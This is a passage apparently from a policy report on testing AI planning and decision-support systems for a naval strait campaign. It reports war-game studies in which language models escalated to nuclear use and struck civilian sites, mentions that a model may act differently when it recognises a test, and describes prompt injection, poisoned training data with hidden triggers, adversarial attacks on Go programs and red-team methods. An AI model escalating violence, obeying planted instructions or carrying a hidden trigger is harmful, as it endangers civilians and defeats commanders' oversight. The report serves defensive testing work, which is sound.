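The president's instructions listed three priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Unexpectedly, when the researchers added this list to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o held fire less often. An instruction to avoid escalation may therefore fail to restrain a model if other aims rank above it. The commander in the strait should have this tested, because the commander's intent lists ships passing every day first.

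Those models are old, and few later studies include human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, instead compares the choices of eight models with records of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015.

### Strikes on civilians

An escalation score does not separate lawful strikes from unlawful ones. Drinkall (2025) adapted the game to do so in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Six nations fought an air war, choosing from 30 actions that included five strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital, and five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station. Each of these ten strikes had an estimate of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

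Drinkall ran 30 games each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models attacked civilian sites. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks a game and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Across the models, the average estimated casualties from the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that checking a single plan could not reveal.

Six nations each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns would take 252 actions, so Llama 3.1 may have attacked civilians only about once in 73 actions. That would still be far too often for a staff that receives hundreds of proposed targets. However, the menu offered "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital" as targets, which no lawful staff would do. The results therefore indicate how often a model selects an unlawful option it is given, which may differ from how often it would generate one itself. The casualty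 estimates are also too rough to use except for comparing models, as Drinkall acknowledges.

### What deadlines did to the models' choices

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions. Payne rated the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions of them. In nine games, the scenario set no deadline. The other twelve ended on a stated turn, between the 12th and the 20th, and the side holding more territory at that point won.

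GPT-5.2 changed the most:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Times it led a state (a game against itself counts twice) | 6 | 8 |
| Median of its most severe action in each game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |
| Times it reached 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher | 1 | 8 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

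If the games were independent, a split as sharp as one in six against eight in eight would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The change is probably real, but the deadline may not have caused it, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. In one deadline game, the models read that the winner would take everything. In another, they read that the enemy was about to launch and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

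The rules also favoured escalation, because territory shifted towards whichever side took the more severe action. Even so, no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times a rule that simulated accidents had raised its choice to that level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

The most widely reported result, which King's College London publicised, is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counts any action rated 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use, and two of those actions are threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower.

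### Which conditions change the advice

A simpler design asks a single question with fixed answers and repeats it many times. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 expert-written scenarios. Varying the country and the wording produced about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

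Repetition explains part of the gap between this and Payne's 95 per cent, because each game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use, 27 per cent of games would include it. The rules and scenarios probably explain much of the rest of the gap. A staff that consults a system every hour for 30 days also gives it many chances to go wrong.

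The country a model was advising affected its choices more than alarming language did. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be appropriate, because their nuclear doctrines differ. An earlier benchmark from Jensen's group, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), tested seven models on 400 scenarios about wider foreign policy. According to Elbaum and Panter, those models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. A tendency in one kind of decision may therefore not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, never chose nuclear use, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven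 models.

Details with no strategic meaning can also change a model's recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the enemy cannot retaliate. In one version, the country was about to win anyway. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. An allied headquarters that works in two languages could get different advice in each.

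All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer considering a current model would have to run the tests again.

### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about what such games measure. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gives a model like GPT-5.2 a threshold for violence that enough pressure can overcome. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Few texts explain how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat.

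*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the games themselves may cause the escalation. In its games, AI players representing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute found ways out of the crisis even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may have affected the results.

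If the objective turns out to be the cause, that would not be very reassuring, because commanders always give a planning system an objective. But staff could then try rewording the objective, which is easier than having a developer retrain the model.

Panda and Reddie also call it a category error to treat games between models as evidence about how humans would fight a nuclear war. They are right, but their objection matters less to a buyer of a decision support system, who needs to know how the model behaves. Payne told Axios (2026), in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already influence human strategists' discussions.

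A model's behaviour in a war game may not predict the advice it would give in a real crisis. A fixed menu of options rules out the conditional offers that diplomats rely on. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. Human players may be bolder in a game because nobody dies. A model has nothing at stake in either setting, but it may behave differently if it recognises the game as a test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about a real war as it unfolded instead of an invented crisis. The models reasoned most reliably about economics and material limits. They were less consistent about signals between governments and unstable leadership, both of which matter greatly for escalation.

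Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature because simple changes help. In a small model, Mistral 7B, turning down the setting that controls randomness reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Having the model write about ways to de-escalate before each move reduced the score by 57 per cent and cut the number of nuclear attacks in ten games from about six to zero. But seeing no attacks in only ten games is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent of games. Their framework also does not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, as they acknowledge, so the calmer advice may have been worse.

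### When restraint is the mistake

A test that measures only escalation would give an excellent score to a system that always recommended surrender. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against other models, partly because its opponents came to predict that it would not retaliate. The games' rules made that outcome likely, but a task force that never returns fire may also invite more attacks.

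A fair standard would therefore count errors in both directions. Before the test, a panel of officers and a military lawyer would read each situation and the orders, then agree on a range of acceptable responses:

| Situation in the strait | Too weak | Acceptable | Too severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy drone follows a convoy but does not attack | Turn the convoy back | Warn, track or jam the drone | Bomb its base |
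| A shore battery fires at a destroyer | Stay in range and do nothing | Intercept the missiles and destroy the battery | Bomb the capital |
| The neighbour's patrol boat blocks a tanker | Abandon the tanker | Call the neighbour's navy and alert the commander | Fire on the boat |

Where the panel disagrees, the range should include any response that a substantial minority would defend. A separate group of officers would then answer the same questions to provide a human benchmark.

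Suppose the officers' answers are too severe 4 per cent of the time and too weak 6 per cent of the time. Model A's answers are too severe 9 per cent of the time and too weak 2 per cent, while Model B's are too severe 1 per cent of the time and too weak 25 per cent. An escalation score would probably rank Model B higher, although its answers fail to protect the convoy in a quarter of cases. Each model does worse than the officers on one of the two measures. Unlawful strikes and breaches of the commander's hard limits need a separate count, because they are not excusable even if officers make the same errors at the same rate.

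The panel should also judge each game as a whole. After the game ends, its members can read the list of strikes, from battery to depot to capital, and decide whether they would have authorised the whole sequence on day 3.

### Running the test before use

Testers should run the finished product, with requests in the staff's usual wording, because Jensen and colleagues warn that added instructions, documents and tools may change a model's behaviour. In the test, the system advises the task force while officers play the enemy, the neighbour and the ally. The system should write its advice freely, as it would in use. Two officers who do not know which model wrote each answer can then rate it on the severity scale.

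To compare models, the tester gives each one the same situations. To find out what tips the advice, the tester varies one condition at a time and then combines them, which Payne's scenarios did not do. In this invented example, the tester ran each version 200 times and counted the games in which the system recommended bombing the capital by day 10:

| | Ordinary wording | "The nation's survival is at stake" |
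|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 4% | 22% |
| Ceasefire on day 12 | 6% | 40% |

The sentence about survival adds 18 points without a deadline and 34 with one, so the combination is the most dangerous. The deadline alone adds only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,900 games per version. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs on one fixed version of a model could show whether menus or set objectives cause escalation.

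The staff can turn such results into limits on use. In the example, the staff could keep dramatic language out of its requests. It could also stop asking this system for strike options when national survival is actually at stake, because that is when the system's advice was least trustworthy in the test. It could still use the system to plan convoys and fuel. Whenever the system recommends an action more severe than any the commander has approved so far, the officer presenting it should show the commander every step since day 1.

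## Testing against an enemy who adapts

A real enemy will look for conditions in which the system fails, whereas an officer who plays the enemy in an escalation test wants to learn how it behaves. People who validate medical and aviation systems seldom face such an adversary. A hospital can test scan-reading software on a sample of patients and expect next year's patients to be similar, because tumours don't adapt to exploit the software's weaknesses. In aviation, investigators can usually recover the wreckage after a crash and work out what happened.

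In the strait, the enemy decides where the missile batteries stand and when they fire, so it chooses many of the situations the system has to handle. It also hides the facts, so the staff may never find out whether a recommendation was right. And it learns from what the system does. If convoys turn back whenever a certain radar on the northern shore switches on, the enemy will soon switch it on every day to stop them.

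Suppose the system fails in 3 per cent of situations on a fair sample, and the enemy can steer it into one of those bad situations half the time. The system then fails in all of that half and in 3 per cent of the rest:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.515

That is a failure rate of about 51.5 per cent. In general, if f is the failure rate in ordinary tests and q is the share of cases the enemy can steer, the failure rate in war is q + (1 − q)f.

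| Share of cases the enemy can steer (q) | Failure rate if f is 3% | Failure rate if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 27.3% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

Cutting ordinary failures by two-thirds helps a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the last. Ordinary tests measure f but give no information about q. *White paper* (2026), a perspective on moving civilian research into defence, likewise argues that a certification argument based on best-case tests fails once an adversary is present.

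### What happened to the Go programs

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, which computers have played better than any human since the 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program. The programs won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the method also worked against other superhuman programs.

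*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first added examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92 per cent of games after further training that used 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to resist. It then lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had already met, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power, beat it 81 per cent of the time. Giving the program much longer to search for each move helped, but the strongest attacker still won 42 per cent of games. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and attackers beat that too. Most of the successful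 attacks were variations on the original one, which amateur players easily learn to counter.

These attackers could play as often as they liked against an exact, unchanging copy of the program. An enemy will rarely have a copy of a headquarters' planning system, with its data and instructions. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that such systems rely partly on commercial models, and an enemy may be able to practise on the public version. Defending in Go is also easier than defending a strait, because both players see the whole board and each has a limited set of legal moves.

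### Decoys and spoofed sensors

Armies used decoys long before AI, and decoys fool people as well as software. They are a particular problem for test scores because the enemy decides how many to build. Suppose that in tests the strait system recognises 90 per cent of real missile launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of decoys for launchers. The proportion of real launchers on its target list then depends on how many decoys the enemy puts on the shore for each real launcher.

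| Situation | Share of listed launchers that are real |
|---|---|
| Exercise with one decoy for each launcher | 90% |
| War with nine decoys for each launcher | 50% |
| War with nine better decoys for each launcher, 40% of which fool the system | 20% |

In the second row, the software is exactly as good as it was in the exercise. The row shows distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose and can keep making worse.

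A second sensor helps if it works on a different principle. If a radar and a heat camera each independently mistake 10 per cent of ordinary decoys for launchers, and the system lists only objects that both identify, 90 per cent of the list is real again, even with nine decoys for each launcher. But the system now misses 19 per cent of real launchers instead of 10. The benefit disappears if the same decoy fools both sensors, so testers need decoys designed to fool both.

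Public evidence about attacks on military sensors comes mostly from laboratories. DARPA's web page for *SABER*, a programme that tests battlefield AI, dates the first demonstrations of manipulated inputs to 2014. It adds that researchers usually worked under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The risk to fielded systems is therefore still "largely unknown", which does not mean it is small.

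A staff might notice such deception when two sensors disagree, when the number of confident detections jumps after a quiet week, or when a launcher never seems to need fuel or a crew. *White paper* recommends that a system monitor its own confidence and fall back on cautious behaviour, fixed in advance, outside the conditions that testers have validated. In the strait, the system could stop ranking targets and show the officer the raw images. But this may suit an enemy, who can then choose when the staff lose the tool. Testers should count how often an opponent can force the fallback as well as how often it prevents a bad recommendation.

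### False reports and planted instructions

A planning system may also read text that comes from the enemy. In a test of nine language models, Li and colleagues replaced part of the intelligence in each scenario with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Replacing 40 per cent of it lowered the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.84 to 0.48, while deleting 40 per cent lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction, when they should have weighed the sources or become more cautious.

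The researchers placed the contradictions at random. An enemy would target the facts that matter most, and might do the same damage with far fewer contradictions. But a staff would probably notice if two-fifths of its intelligence conflicted and, unlike the models, could ask someone about it.

Text can also contain instructions meant for the software. A language model receives its user's orders and the documents it reads in the same form, as text, so it may obey a sentence in a document as if the user had typed it. Developers call this prompt injection, and they measure it more often than any other attack described here. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these figures, which come from Anthropic's comparison of its own models with rivals:

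| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

An enemy that can get one document into a headquarters' files can probably get 15 in, so the right-hand column is more useful. If the attempts were independent, it would show 3 per cent and 38 per cent. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that some test situations are much easier to attack than others. This helps the enemy, who can return to an easy situation after finding one.

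An attack's success depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. A supplier's score from one product is therefore weak evidence about another, so a buyer needs results from the planning tool itself.

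Training a model against attacks makes it more resistant to them, up to a point. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model, also called GPT-Red, that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it found more successful attacks than human testers did. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's average success rate against that model in the same scenarios fell below 4 per cent.

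The remaining results show the same pattern as those from Go. GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from the competition. Against strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training, its success rate ranged from just over half to 89 per cent, depending on the test. Some of those failures may be grading errors, and OpenAI deliberately chose hard attacks, but a buyer who saw only the perfect score would badly overestimate the model's robustness. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

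Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs the blog, goes further and calls complete prevention impossible in the general case. One of his readers objected that the proof behind this claim concerns a different kind of attack, and that a future design might separate a system's orders from the text it reads. Until someone builds such a design, a headquarters can limit the damage by ensuring that the part of the system that reads outside documents cannot issue orders or change the commander's limits. A successful attack could then produce a bad paragraph but could not send an aircraft. The most common signs of an attack would be a recommendation that reverses when the staff remove a single document, or an action that nobody requested.

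### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An enemy might also corrupt a model before anyone buys it. Language models learn from huge collections of public web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant as models grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Using 100 such documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though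 the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

This result is worrying mainly because it removes a comforting assumption. It does not show that an enemy could plant a preference for bad convoy routes. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and gibberish is easy to notice. In smaller experiments, the team also taught models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests, but these are simple behaviours too. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch.

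Poisoning without a trigger, which makes a model slightly wrong about a whole class of cases, should show up in ordinary tests if the testers collected their own data. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a test of 3,000 random requests has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Guessing at the trigger may not help either, because the models Souly and colleagues trained usually behaved normally when they were given a similar phrase. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden behaviours can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke them.

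If only the exact trigger phrase works, a defender might be able to disable it with a program that rewords incoming reports before the model reads them. Souly and colleagues did not test this defence. Rewording can also lose details that a planner needs, and it would not work against a trigger such as a particular place or type of ship.

An earlier and more dependable protection is to control who can alter the model and its data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that every assessment of a military AI system review its data as well as its performance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to try out a secure data centre for running and further training its models. Neither measure covers the public web pages that a commercial supplier used to train the original model.

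### How a red team tests a system

A red team is a group with permission to attack a system as an enemy would, so that its owners can fix the faults. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) outlines such a test for military AI agents. A panel of operators writes typical instructions, such as redirecting surveillance or aborting a mission. The red team then surrounds each instruction with false intelligence, spoofed sensor data or planted text, to make the system interpret the order in a way that favours the enemy. The test checks whether the system still does what the operators meant. The proposal has no published results yet, but a staff could adapt it to a planning tool fairly easily.

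In the strait, the testers would first run 40 situations without interference, to learn how often the system fails anyway. The red team then tries to make the top-ranked plan break one of the commander's limits without the staff noticing. Three separate teams could attempt this with different amounts of knowledge, as in these invented results:

| What the red team knows | Successes in 40 situations |
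|---|---|
| Only public information about the force | 2 |
| The commercial model inside the product, which it can query | 9 |
| A full copy of the system, with its instructions | 22 |

Each row gives an estimate of q for an enemy with that much access. If the enemy has only the commercial model, q is 22.5 per cent, and a system that ordinarily fails 3 per cent of the time would fail about 25 per cent of the time. The gap between the second and third rows shows how much the force relies on secrecy, and how much reliability it would lose if the enemy obtained a laptop.

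A successful attack proves that the system can be beaten, but a score of zero in 40 shows only that this team found no attack in the time it had. An enemy might still find one, so testers should report the team's skills, hours and access alongside its score. After the developer fixes a fault, a new team should look for new attacks, because replaying the old ones would repeat the mistake that made the defended Go programs look safe.

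Red teams also need to attack the whole product. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. Testing the language model alone would not have shown whether the rest of the vending system would stop those actions.

### SABER

The Pentagon's main public effort of this kind is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced in March 2025. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the military had no well-developed way to check AI systems already in the field for such weaknesses. SABER is meant to build a red team that other parts of the Pentagon can copy.

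Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the flow of data and the links between them. His plan has four stages: four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, nine more against drones, and a final stage in which the team writes up its methods. DARPA tells bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that attackers will receive different amounts of information about the system, and that they must consider effects on several sensors at once.

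DARPA appears not to have published results from any exercise. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, which suggests the work will run into 2028.

Even good results from SABER would only partly answer the question for a commander who takes advice from software, because SABER tests vehicles and aircraft that steer themselves. Bastian contrasts this with the work of private companies, which concentrate on attacking language models. The planning system in the strait combines a language model with military sensors and secret reports, a combination that SABER's exercises will not cover. SABER's rules about access and multiple sensors would transfer easily to that system, but its success rates would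 not.

### When nobody knows the truth

During a war, testers often don't have the correct answers to check the system against. Suppose the system reports that strikes have destroyed 15 of the enemy's 20 launchers, and drone pictures show a burning object each time. The pictures would look much the same if 12 of those objects were decoys.

The best available remedy is to look for consequences that the enemy could fake only by undermining its own goals. If 15 of its 20 launchers are gone, missile launches should fall by about three-quarters, provided the other five fire no faster than before. If launches fall by only 15 per cent, the staff should suspect that most of the launchers survived. The enemy could hide the surviving launchers by holding its fire, but that would let the convoys through.

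Staffs can also run tests where they already know the right answer. They could hide 20 of their own vehicles on a friendly coast without telling the system's operators, then count how many the system finds. This only tests the system against the way friendly troops hide vehicles, so it works best when the troops copy methods they have seen the enemy use. Finally, the force can save each recommendation with the original images and reports, and check its accuracy if it later captures the ground. The results may come too late for the campaign but in time for the next version of the software.

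### Secret data and an absent opponent

Outside experts find many of the faults in commercial AI, but they cannot test a system on classified reports. Few people can, compared with the amount of testing needed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on May 1, 2026, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

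A force can have outsiders test a system on secret data without releasing the data. The outsiders write the attacks and the scoring program, a cleared officer runs them on the secret network, and only the scores come back. The force can also publish fictional packets of documents that resemble the secret ones, then run several systems on both sets to check whether the ranking stays the same. If it does not, the public score is a poor guide to performance on the secret documents. Under both methods, outsiders cannot examine the individual failures, which are usually the most informative part.

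The absence of the real enemy is harder to remedy. A red team drawn from the same navy has read the same manuals and may share the planners' blind spots. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose simulated "military ranges", realistic practice areas where testers stress decision support systems. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red can make more attempts and keep at it longer, although Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not. A sensible programme would use both human and automated attackers, and would include intelligence officers who have studied how this particular enemy deceives, but nobody can know before the war starts how closely the result resembles the real opponent.

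### Results that expire

Kane and Chaudhry call the old approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete because generative models keep changing. An adaptive enemy makes it obsolete even when the model stays the same. In February 2024, the developer of the Go-playing program KataGo added two newly discovered attacks to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that beat the May version in 56 per cent of games, even though the program was searching far more deeply than it needs to beat humans.

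No formula can predict how long such a test will stay useful, because that depends on how much the enemy sees and how quickly it learns. *White paper* proposes continuous assurance, which means looking for manipulation throughout a system's life, from design to daily operation. For the strait, a small red team could work during the campaign and turn every deception the force discovers into a new test within days. The staff would then have a record of how well the system resists deception from week to week.

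The force can also slow the enemy's learning. An opponent learns most from a system whose advice it can observe and whose software it can obtain, so testers should check what the enemy could learn from each convoy as well as whether the convoy arrives. Keeping some sensors in reserve for an emergency preserves an advantage, but it gives the system less information day to day and gives operators less practice with those sensors.

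### Advice that is too predictable

Probasco and colleagues compare forecasting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors, where more data cannot remove all the uncertainty. A commander wants to be just as hard for the enemy to predict, but a system that always recommends the plan with the best score makes the commander predictable.

Suppose the convoy can leave at dawn or after dark. An ambush at dawn would lose 10 points and an ambush after dark 20, because rescue is harder, and an enemy who waits at the wrong time achieves nothing. If the convoy always leaves at dawn because an ambush then does less damage, the enemy will learn to wait then, and the expected loss is 10. The game-theoretic solution is to choose at random each day, with a two-thirds chance of leaving at dawn. The average loss is then 6.7 points whether the enemy waits at dawn (⅔ × 10)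 or after dark (⅓ × 20), so even an enemy who learns these odds can't increase it.

Choosing at random between plans conflicts with the usual way of scoring recommendations. A test that counts dawn as the correct answer would mark a third of the best possible advice as wrong, and a consistency test would penalise the variation. Testers should judge the whole mix of recommendations against an opponent who knows the odds of each. A short program, rather than the language model, should make the random choice from plans that have passed every other check, because the model's output varies with odds that nobody has set. Random choice doesn't help when all the plans share a weakness. If the plans for both departure times fail to allow for mines, the enemy can use mines against either one.

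## Deciding whether to field, retest or withdraw a system

After testing, someone has to decide whether the strait system is good enough to advise a real commander, and decide again with each new version and whenever the staff notices something wrong. In the United States, the most detailed rules for this decision do not cover language models, and the framework that should cover them is not due until June 2027.

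### The Pentagon's testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for operational testing of AI, which means testing a whole system with its users in realistic conditions. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it with another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. This last set must contain no examples from the other three and must allow for faulty inputs and situations unlike those in the training data. For the strait, it might include a garbled fuel report or an allied destroyer of an unfamiliar class.

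The manual covers buying and maintaining a system. The last row of this table adds the commander, who has to decide whether to use the system for a particular task.

| Who | Must be satisfied that | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager, who runs the purchase | Testers can examine the model and its data, and a plan exists for testing after fielding | Contract terms, descriptions of the model and data, events that trigger a retest |
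| Operational test agency | The system works in realistic conditions and its users notice when it goes wrong | Results on the hidden set, trials with officers |
| Official who approves the purchase | The remaining risk is acceptable | Test reports |
| Commander | The tests covered this task, enemy and force | Test claims and known faults, in plain language |

But the December 2024 text expressly excludes generative AI until testing procedures for it "mature". It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked with ship types. The manual would therefore cover a ship-recognition model inside the strait system but not the language model that writes the convoy plans. Testers can still borrow most of the procedures. Those that require access to training data and the model's internal parameters may be the hardest to apply, because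 a company that sells one general-purpose model to everybody has reasons to refuse.

The office that issued the manual has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying some of its functions were redundant. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

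### Waivers and the 30-day rule

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which set the 30-day rule for new commercial models, also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they come from a statute. It could therefore waive a procedure in the manual, which is Pentagon policy rather than statute.

Congress's fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to form a team, led by its chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and time periods for validation, and the team must match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system.

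A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and meets other conditions. Maven would presumably qualify. A planning tool used by 60 officers in one task force might not, even if its advice could lead to war with a neighbouring country.

Memorandum 11, which the White House issued on June 5, 2026, adds testing duties. It requires the Pentagon (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. Other officials must draw up a plan for computing facilities that includes a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. The first objection needs qualifying, because the memorandum does specify who must write the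 test methods, though not who can stop a system that fails them.

The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they get the most advanced models quickly. Kane and Chaudhry also write that it mandates deploying new models within a month, but its text contains no such limit.

| Duty | Source | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Form the model-assessment team | Section 1533 | June 1, 2026 |
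| Adopt a security policy for AI systems | Section 1512 | June 16, 2026 |
| Hold first demonstrations of the lead AI projects | AI strategy | July 2026 |
| Report on threats to AI systems | Section 1512 | August 31, 2026 |
| Update Directive 3000.09, issue a policy on governing AI and plan the test range | Memorandum 11 | September 3, 2026 |
| Submit standard test methods and a joint risk strategy | Memorandum 11 | October 3, 2026 |
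| Name lead organisations for each field of AI use | Section 1533 | January 1, 2027 |
| Finish the assessment framework | Section 1533 | June 1, 2027 |
| Finish assessing major systems | Section 1533 | January 1, 2028 |

The section 1512 dates come from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The first six deadlines in the table have passed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the July demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects by mid-August. The revised directive appears not to be public. For several other duties, the lack of a public record would be weak evidence of a missed deadline, because section 1533 requires briefings to congressional committees, not to the public, and the test methods go to White House officials for review before any publication.

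The order of the deadlines is itself a problem. The framework is due almost 17 months after the strategy, and a headquarters that follows the 30-day rule could install several generations of models in that time. The buyer has to write the standard until the framework is due.

### What the next defence act may change

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on December 8, 2026. Both chambers still have to pass it. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for certain purchases, and deputy directors for the operational testing office.

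Earlier drafts went further on AI. According to Arms Control Today, the version that the Senate committee approved in June would make the shrunken testing office responsible for ensuring that AI and autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee combined an incident-reporting programme with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. These provisions bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act that the president signs.

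### How NATO and Britain approach approval

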